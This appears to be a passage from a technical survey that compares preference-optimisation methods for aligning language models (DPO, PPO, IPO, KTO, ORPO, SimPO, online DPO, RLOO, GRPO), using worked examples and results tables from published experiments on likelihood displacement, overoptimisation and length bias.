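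For Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO both started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the policy always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%, its best result at any temperature tested. PPO's quality fell much more at higher temperatures, sometimes to the level of the original GPT-J. DPO also had a higher best win rate than best-of-n sampling with a learned reward model.

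The direct comparison between DPO and PPO depended on the judge:

| Judge | DPO's win rate against PPO |
|---|---|
| People | 58% |
| GPT-4, with instructions that also asked for a concise summary | 54% |
| GPT-4, with instructions that asked only about the important points | 47% |

The simpler instructions led GPT-4 to favour longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The human result comes from 272 responses, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points if the responses were independent.

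The two summarisation policies were then tested on news articles, which neither had been trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This was early evidence that DPO's gains could carry over to new kinds of prompt, even though DPO trained without the additional unlabelled Reddit posts that PPO used.

The dialogue test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. DPO's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset and did about as well as, or better than, the best of 128 samples. But the test had no strong PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model that others had trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

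These results were promising for a method with almost no tuning. But the evidence that DPO beat a working PPO system was limited to sentiment and summarisation tasks. Rafailov and colleagues also left open whether a slight decline late in the dialogue runs was overoptimisation.

### An explanation for PPO's instability

The derivation also suggests why PPO can be unstable. In the three-response example, the best policy gives every response the same net reward after the KL penalty, 1.077 (for C, 1.2 − 0.123). If the critic predicts 1.077, every response has an advantage of zero and the policy does not change. If it predicts 0.9, every response has an advantage of +0.177, so each update makes whichever response the policy sampled more likely, which adds noise.

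The ideal baseline here is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a critic can learn to estimate it but can be hard to train. Some earlier systems instead used the score of one human-written answer, which is a very noisy estimate. DPO needs no estimate because the term cancels within each pair of answers. The algebra supports a poorly estimated baseline as one cause of instability, but none of the experiments changed PPO's baseline alone to measure its effect.

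### IPO: a finite target

DPO has a problem when all the labels for a pair agree. The best-fitting difference in reward is then infinite, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is. This is common because most datasets have only one label per pair. Even with three labels, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all three about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that RLHF has some protection against this because its reward model usually underfits the labels, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO loses that protection by removing the reward model.

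Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the policy that supplied the data. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the KL penalty. For each pair, the loss is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

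In the worked pair above, $h$ is 3 and the target is 5, so the squared loss has fallen from 25 to 4. If $h$ rose to 8, this loss would go back up to 9 and the gradient would push $h$ back towards 5, whereas DPO's loss would keep falling.

With only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one that always wins, the formulas give these probabilities for the winner:

| $\beta$ | DPO | IPO |
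|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in simulations with three or four possible responses. The simulations show the flaw clearly, but they don't measure how much it harms a language model, because early stopping also limits how far the policy moves when a language model is trained.

Researchers still use IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses the IPO loss in a safety-training method, partly because the objective is bounded. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study how the choice of responses to compare affects the final policy, because IPO's formula separates that choice from the effect of the reference model.

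### KTO: ratings of single responses

Users often rate one answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without seeing an alternative. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. (The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.) With $\ell = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the default loss is

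$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big) \;\text{ for a good response}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big) \;\text{ for a bad one}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If training raises the probability of a good response in a way that also moves the policy far from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing the KL divergence properly would require new samples, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt.

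The two responses from the worked pair can be treated as separate ratings, so each loss is calculated without using the other response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an invented $z_0$ of 1, the good response has $\ell = 2$ and a loss of 0.475, and the bad one has $\ell = -1$ and a loss of 0.450.

KTO gives good and bad responses equal weight by default, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces it with the idea that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient, in line with prospect theory, which holds that losses weigh more than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when good responses had 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, each good response would get 10 to 15 times the weight of each bad one.

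KTO also reduces the weight of labels that strongly contradict the implicit reward, while DPO gives them nearly its maximum weight. When a label contradicts the implicit reward by a scaled margin of 3, DPO's update weight is 95% of its maximum and KTO's is 18% of its own. Mislabelled examples therefore affect KTO less, but it may also fail to learn from correct examples that are difficult.

In tests on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on the Llama models, where DPO's answers became much longer. To check that KTO didn't depend on pairs hidden in its training data, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from a set of human-rated conversations, which removed 72% of the data. Trained on the rest, KTO had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 60.0%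 for DPO trained on the full pairs, but the margins of error were about 3.6 points each, so the ranges overlap.

Unpaired labels are easier to collect than pairs but no more trustworthy, and the GPT-4o update showed that user ratings may favour flattery. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to language models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. These papers show continued research interest in KTO, but they don't show which losses companies use for their products.

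### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

Odds ratio preference optimisation, from *ORPO* (2024), combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss. In the notation of *RainbowPO* (2024), it is

$$-\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p = \exp\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $p$ is a typical probability per token, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are its values for the chosen and rejected responses. The first term trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, and the second increases the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If both responses in the worked pair have 40 tokens, then $p_w = 0.607$ and $p_l = 0.535$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first term is 0.50 and the second is 0.06, so most of the loss comes from the imitation term.

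Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also uses the average log-probability per token, but without the imitation term:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response must lead the rejected one before the loss falls to 0.693. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, that lead is 0.5 nats per token. In the worked pair, the lead is only 0.125, so the loss is 1.14. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows past 0.5, whereas IPO's loss rises once the lead passes its target.

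ORPO and SimPO both need 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy and don't need to store reference probabilities. They lose DPO's link to the RLHF objective because neither loss measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. ORPO still has a term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, while SimPO relies more on its settings and on stopping training in time.

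Ethayarajh and colleagues compared several of these losses on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Each method made one pass over the same preference data:

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
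| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |

Removing KTO's reference model lowered its score by six points on mathematics and one on reasoning, and made the results more sensitive to the weights on good and bad responses. ORPO's low mathematics score is weaker evidence against it, because ORPO can replace supervised fine-tuning and the model tested had already been through supervised fine-tuning. KTO's developers ran the comparison themselves and concluded that no single loss is best for every task.

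## Which problems remain with direct preference optimisation, and does it match RL?

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured against the reference model. In the earlier worked pair, the loss would still be 0.554 if the chosen response's log-probability fell from −22 to −23 and the rejected one's from −24 to −28. The chosen response would then have lost 63% of its probability and the rejected one 98%. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so other responses would have become more likely, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on how good those responses are.

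### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. They produced it with a single prompt and answers of one token. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one pair. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

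| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Included "Yes" |

The shift in the first row is harmless, since "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other three, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. Earlier explanations attributed the effect to long responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, because the effect also appeared with one-token responses and a single prompt, and in models that skipped the fine-tuning.

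This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. The model represents the text so far and each possible next token as vectors (lists of numbers). To score a token, it multiplies the token's vector by the text's vector entry by entry and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities. A DPO update moves the text's vector in the direction given by the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, this subtraction removes much of the meaning they share.

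In this invented example, the first number in each vector stands for how positive the answer is, and the second for some unrelated property. "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 1), so the score of "Yes" changes by 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 1) | +0.5 | 60% | 42% |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 10% | 2% |
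| Yes | (1, 1) | +1.5 | 30% | 56% |

"No" was 6 times as likely as "Never" and is now 21 times as likely, so the loss has fallen. But "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the steps of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

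$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. To test the score, researchers sorted a standard preference dataset by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the fall.

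The most worrying result is that DPO can make models refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it trains them to refuse. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests and labelled refusals as better. These models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal of training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

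The proposed remedy is to keep only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Training on the lowest 5% raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term to the loss did, although that term also prevented refusal rates from dropping. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The filter therefore discards at least 85% of the labels in this dataset, which wastes much more work when people label the pairs than when a program does.

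Displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. It caused harm here because a refusal and a harmful answer are opposites, and most pairs contained two answers of the same kind. IPO gave similar results. Its finite target limits how far apart the probabilities of the two responses move, but it doesn't stop both from falling.

### Responses that nobody compared

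Probability can also move to responses that the data never covered, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example with three possible responses and a single label, which prefers the first to the second:

| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
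| Best policy for RL with a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and the trained model gives the preferred one probability $a$ and the rejected one probability $b$, the DPO loss on the pair is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, whether $a$ is 10% or 100%. If $a$ is 10%, the other 90% can go to responses outside the pair, including ones to which the reference model gives zero probability. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward, so it keeps those responses at zero.

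Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model and the KL penalty also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model. In theory, DPO can therefore produce any flawed policy that PPO can, as well as some that PPO would not.

The contrast would be less sharp in practice, because a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it one point above all the others. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum gives the bad response a probability of about 2%. If the reward model scores it two points above the others, that probability rises to over 99%. The KL penalty therefore protects strongly against small errors in the reward model but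 does little against large ones.

The theorem also concerns which policies minimise the loss, and training may never reach the bad ones. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, however, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 11% to 23%. The reward model in the same test also gave some uncovered responses too high a reward, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

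### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no reward model for the policy to exploit, but too much training still makes its answers worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

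As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, it often peaked after a quarter of a single pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, particularly with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in the square root of KL fitted them about equally well. The fit is therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and falls than that it follows the particular curve in Gao and colleagues' formula.

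Length explains only part of this. A version of DPO that corrects for length had higher length-adjusted win rates, but its win rate still rose and fell, and at low KL it did worse than ordinary DPO. Length influenced the implicit reward most in the smallest model and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature in the data.

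Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the same gaps in coverage, which allow many policies to fit the labels equally well. In a toy model that built short sequences from three possible actions, all three losses shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

A fall in the probability of the chosen response doesn't show when to stop training, because win rates improved during the early part of that fall. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A team using DPO therefore has to evaluate finished answers separately, as a team using PPO does.

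### Three differences between DPO and PPO

Most comparisons of DPO with PPO change three things at once: the loss, the age of the responses and the source of the labels.

| Method | Loss | Responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Pairwise | Fixed before training | Usually people or a strong model |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | New ones each round | Usually a reward model |
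| Online DPO | Pairwise | From the current policy | A reward model |
| PPO | Clipped policy gradient | From the current policy | A reward model |

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared offline DPO with PPO on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO had the higher average on all five, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The differences in particular skills were larger and much less consistent:

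| Skill | PPO's average lead (points) | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Instruction-following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |

PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, collected from a public chatbot-ranking site, where DPO made the model much less safe. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores differed by no more than 0.7 points. PPO's advantage in coding is more convincing because it appeared on all five datasets. Ivison and colleagues also found that models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

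The choice of data affected performance far more than the algorithm did. With DPO alone, the overall average score ranged from 51.5 on the worst of 14 datasets to 61.0 on the best, while switching from DPO to PPO added an average of 0.7 points.

Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage for PPO. On a dialogue task using Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons with offline DPO and lost 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

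On programming problems, unit tests supplied the reward for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO, so a learned reward model played no part. These are the shares of problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts:

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO before tuning | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
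| PPO after tuning | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Tuned PPO clearly did best, but the first version of PPO did worse than everything else in the table. The improvement came from normalising advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. A team without the time to find such settings could reasonably have concluded from its own runs that DPO was better. PPO's benefit also depended on the model, since at 7 billion parameters even tuned PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning.

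Offline DPO solved 0% of the test problems in a harder set of programming contests, compared with 15.2% for the supervised model and 22.4% for PPO, and it often wrote meaningless code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Such programs can share a lot of text, so likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of the failure, though the experiment didn't test for it.

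### The same loss with old and new responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained both offline and online policies with the IPO loss to isolate the effect of the responses' age. The offline policy trained on a fixed set of response pairs. The online policy generated its own pairs, and a preference model, trained on the fixed set, labelled them. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and judged the results.

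The online policy reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. This is surprising because its preference model learned only from the pairs that the offline policy also trained on. The setup also favoured the offline policy, which learned directly from the gold model's labels and whose curve combined results from many settings, while the online policy used only one.

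Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations:

| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Train offline on all the online run's pairs, shuffled | Little improvement on three of four datasets |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| The preference model judges pairs more accurately | Compare policies' accuracy on pairs with their win rates | Accuracy didn't predict win rate |
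| Pairwise losses are at fault | Imitate the better response in each pair instead | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Raise its size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but didn't close |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the online run's pairs in their original order reproduces that run, apart from rounding errors. Shuffling the pairs removes most of the benefit, even though every response and label stays the same. Order matters because, in the original order, each pair comes from the policy as it was at that point in training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

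The results don't rule out every explanation. With the imitation loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so wider coverage seems to matter more there. On the chatbot-comparison data, shuffling did little harm even with the pairwise loss. The models were also small and old for 2024.

Offline training improved most when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. This is in tension with the advice from Razin and colleagues, because two responses from the same policy are more relevant to its next update but also more likely to resemble each other, and similar pairs cause the most displacement. One way to get pairs that are both relevant and distinct is to sample several responses from the policy and compare the best with the worst.

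Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this kind of pair in a newer test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same reward model labelled the responses for every method. Offline DPO used responses from the starting policy, online DPO used the current policy for each update, and a semi-online version refreshed the generating policy every 10 updates. They also ran GRPO. GPT-4o judged the answers on two sets of general instructions:

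| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO changes only the age of the responses, and it added 22 points on the first test and 12 on the second. GRPO also uses fresh responses but has a different loss, and switching to it from online DPO lowered one score by 5 points and raised the other by 4. This is the clearest evidence that offline DPO's main weakness is its old data and that its loss can compete with RL.

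The pattern was the same on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. On one standard test, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while the methods that refreshed the policy during training all raised it to between 57% and 59%. Refreshing the policy only once every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9%.

A reward model matters too, since Google DeepMind's online method did far less well without one.

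### What online DPO brings back

Online DPO restores much of the complexity that DPO had removed. It has to generate responses throughout training and score them with a reward model, and it can no longer compute the reference probabilities in advance. By the earlier byte count, the reward model raises the total memory for 7-billion-parameter models from 126 GB with offline DPO to 140 GB. PPO, which also needs a critic, uses 252 GB.

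Online training also brings back the dependence between policy and reward model. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model labelled the online policy's new responses less accurately as training went on, because they looked less and less like its training data. The online policy also overoptimised, though its performance peaked higher than the offline policy's before declining.

Iterative DPO loosens this dependence by training in rounds. In each round, Xu and colleagues generated new responses, labelled them with a reward model and trained on them, using the latest policy as the new reference model. The KL constraint then applies to each round separately, so the policy can drift further from the original model than a single round would allow.

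They tested this on a dataset that labels both safety and helpfulness, with safety taking priority. Offline DPO at first produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's own safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%, in line with what Razin and colleagues later found about similar pairs. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, compared with 99.5% for PPO, but mostly at the expense of helpfulness, on which its answers scored 4.65 points lower than PPO's.

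### Newer results and developers' choices

A 2026 comparison found that the ranking changed with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics with the same software for every method. These are the accuracies on new problems from the same benchmark:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
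| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| Offline DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Online RL (a form of GRPO) | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run |

DPO scored slightly higher than RL on the smallest model but nine points lower on the next size up. At 7 billion parameters, DPO gained 8 points and SimPO gained 10, but there was no RL run to compare them with. On harder mathematics problems, RL's advantage disappeared, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policies all scored within 0.54 points of one another.

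The benchmark partly measured formatting. A 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the answers right under lenient marking but 10.7% under the strict marking used for the rankings. SimPO's poor results on small models may also reflect its settings. The listed $\beta$ is 0.1 and the margin $\gamma$ is 0.5. If that $\beta$ applied to SimPO too, the chosen response would need a lead of 5 nats per token to reach the margin, ten times the lead in the earlier SimPO example.

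Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five random seeds each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than the original, which could be a real gain that five seeds were too few to confirm. Still, years of new loss functions seem to have improved DPO less than fresh responses did in the tests by Lanchantin and colleagues.

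Developers have based their choices on cost and the type of task as much as on these rankings. In 2024, Xu and colleagues described ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO, and contrasted them with academic benchmarks, where DPO often had the best results. Rafailov and colleagues cite Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, as an example of the growing use of direct methods, and note that these methods need less computing. Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best overall performance.

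In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described both DPO and GRPO as standard. DPO became popular for open-ended tasks because offline training is simple, and GRPO spread after its success in training models that reason at length. Their semi-online results offer a practical compromise. The policy that generates responses needs refreshing only every 10 or 100 updates, so it can generate many responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

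## Can RL be kept while removing the critic, the learned reward model or the human labels?

Much of RL's advantage over offline DPO comes from training on fresh responses from the current model, which can be done without some of the other parts of an RLHF system. Some methods drop the critic, and others drop the learned reward model or the human labels, but each then needs another way to do what the removed part did.

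### A baseline from the other responses

Averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt gives a baseline much like the critic's, without another network. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) compares each of $k$ responses with the average of the other $k-1$:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

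$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

Here is an invented group of four responses. The last three columns repeat the calculation with the same average reward but differences a hundred times smaller:

| Response | Reward | RLOO | GRPO | Reward, smaller differences | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.67 | +1.67 | 0.505 | +0.0067 | +1.67 |
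| B | 0.2 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.497 | −0.0040 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 0.499 | −0.0013 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 0.499 | −0.0013 | −0.33 |

Leaving a response's own reward out of the baseline, as RLOO does, makes little difference. Including it multiplies every advantage by $(k-1)/k$, or three-quarters for four responses, which a higher learning rate can undo. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards matters far more. When the differences between rewards shrink proportionally, RLOO's advantages shrink too, while GRPO's stay the same. If four responses are equally good and the reward model's scores differ by a few thousandths through noise, GRPO updates the policy as strongly as if one response had been clearly better.

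*OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The constant reduces this amplification only if it is about as large as the standard deviation, which is 0.003 in the second group. The estimate also depends on how the software computes the standard deviation. The table divides the sum of squares by four, and dividing by three would give response A an advantage of 1.44.

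### Less memory, more rollouts

Removing the critic cuts the memory needed for RLHF with 7-billion-parameter models from PPO's 252 GB to 140 GB, the same as online DPO. This assumes the critic is as large as the policy, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typical. InstructGPT's largest policy had a much smaller critic, and removing it would have saved only about 3% of the total memory.

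Without a critic, the baseline is noisier or training needs more rollouts. If the rewards for a prompt vary independently, the variance of an RLOO advantage with $k$ responses per prompt is $1 + 1/(k-1)$ times what it would be with a perfect baseline. That is double for two responses, a third more for four and under 2% more for 64. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question in its GRPO runs. A batch of 1,024 rollouts can cover 1,024 prompts once each, but only 16 prompts in groups of 64, so a team using larger groups has to generate more text or learn from fewer prompts per update. In their usual form, RLOO and GRPO also give every token in a response the same advantage, whatever it contributed.

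### Does RLHF need PPO's safeguards?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that RLHF has little need for most of PPO's components. Many of these were developed to handle noisy, destructive updates in older RL tasks, where policies often start from random weights. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expected its updates to be less noisy.

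In their PPO runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off did no harm. This doesn't conflict with the earlier collapses after eight or more passes over the same data, because here the policy had moved little between generating each batch and training on it. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where GAE uses the critic only as a baseline, and fell steadily at lower values, which give more weight to the critic's later predictions.

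They then compared several algorithms on models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers from the datasets:

| Method | Critic | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient for each token | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
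| RLOO, two responses | No | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO in every setting tested, but removing the critic explains only a small part of the gap. On Llama, the largest gain, 20 points, came from switching from PPO to a plain policy gradient that still had a critic. Replacing the critic with a running average of past rewards added at most 3 points. Comparing four responses to the same prompt then added 6 to 9 points, though it also gave the policy more rollouts to learn from.

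PPO may have been badly tuned for the Llama test. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. Programming experiments by Xu and colleagues showed how much tuning can change PPO's results. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and did not study overoptimisation, which a better baseline can't prevent.

### Two biases in GRPO

GRPO as originally published also divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, while short right answers are rewarded more per token than long ones.

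*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a version that removes the division by both length and standard deviation. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, this growth slowed and wrong answers were much shorter. Many researchers had taken growing length as a sign that RL was teaching models to reason, but these results suggest that GRPO's formula caused part of the growth.

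The same fault appears outside GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues inspected, including those in OpenRLHF and verl, divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a similar effect in a simpler method, where training on both right and wrong answers produced longer responses than training on right answers alone.

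Later methods correct the length bias in other ways. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation (DAPO) gives every token equal weight, whichever response it belongs to. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) applies its probability ratio to whole responses instead of single tokens, but *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds a length bias there too and corrects for it.

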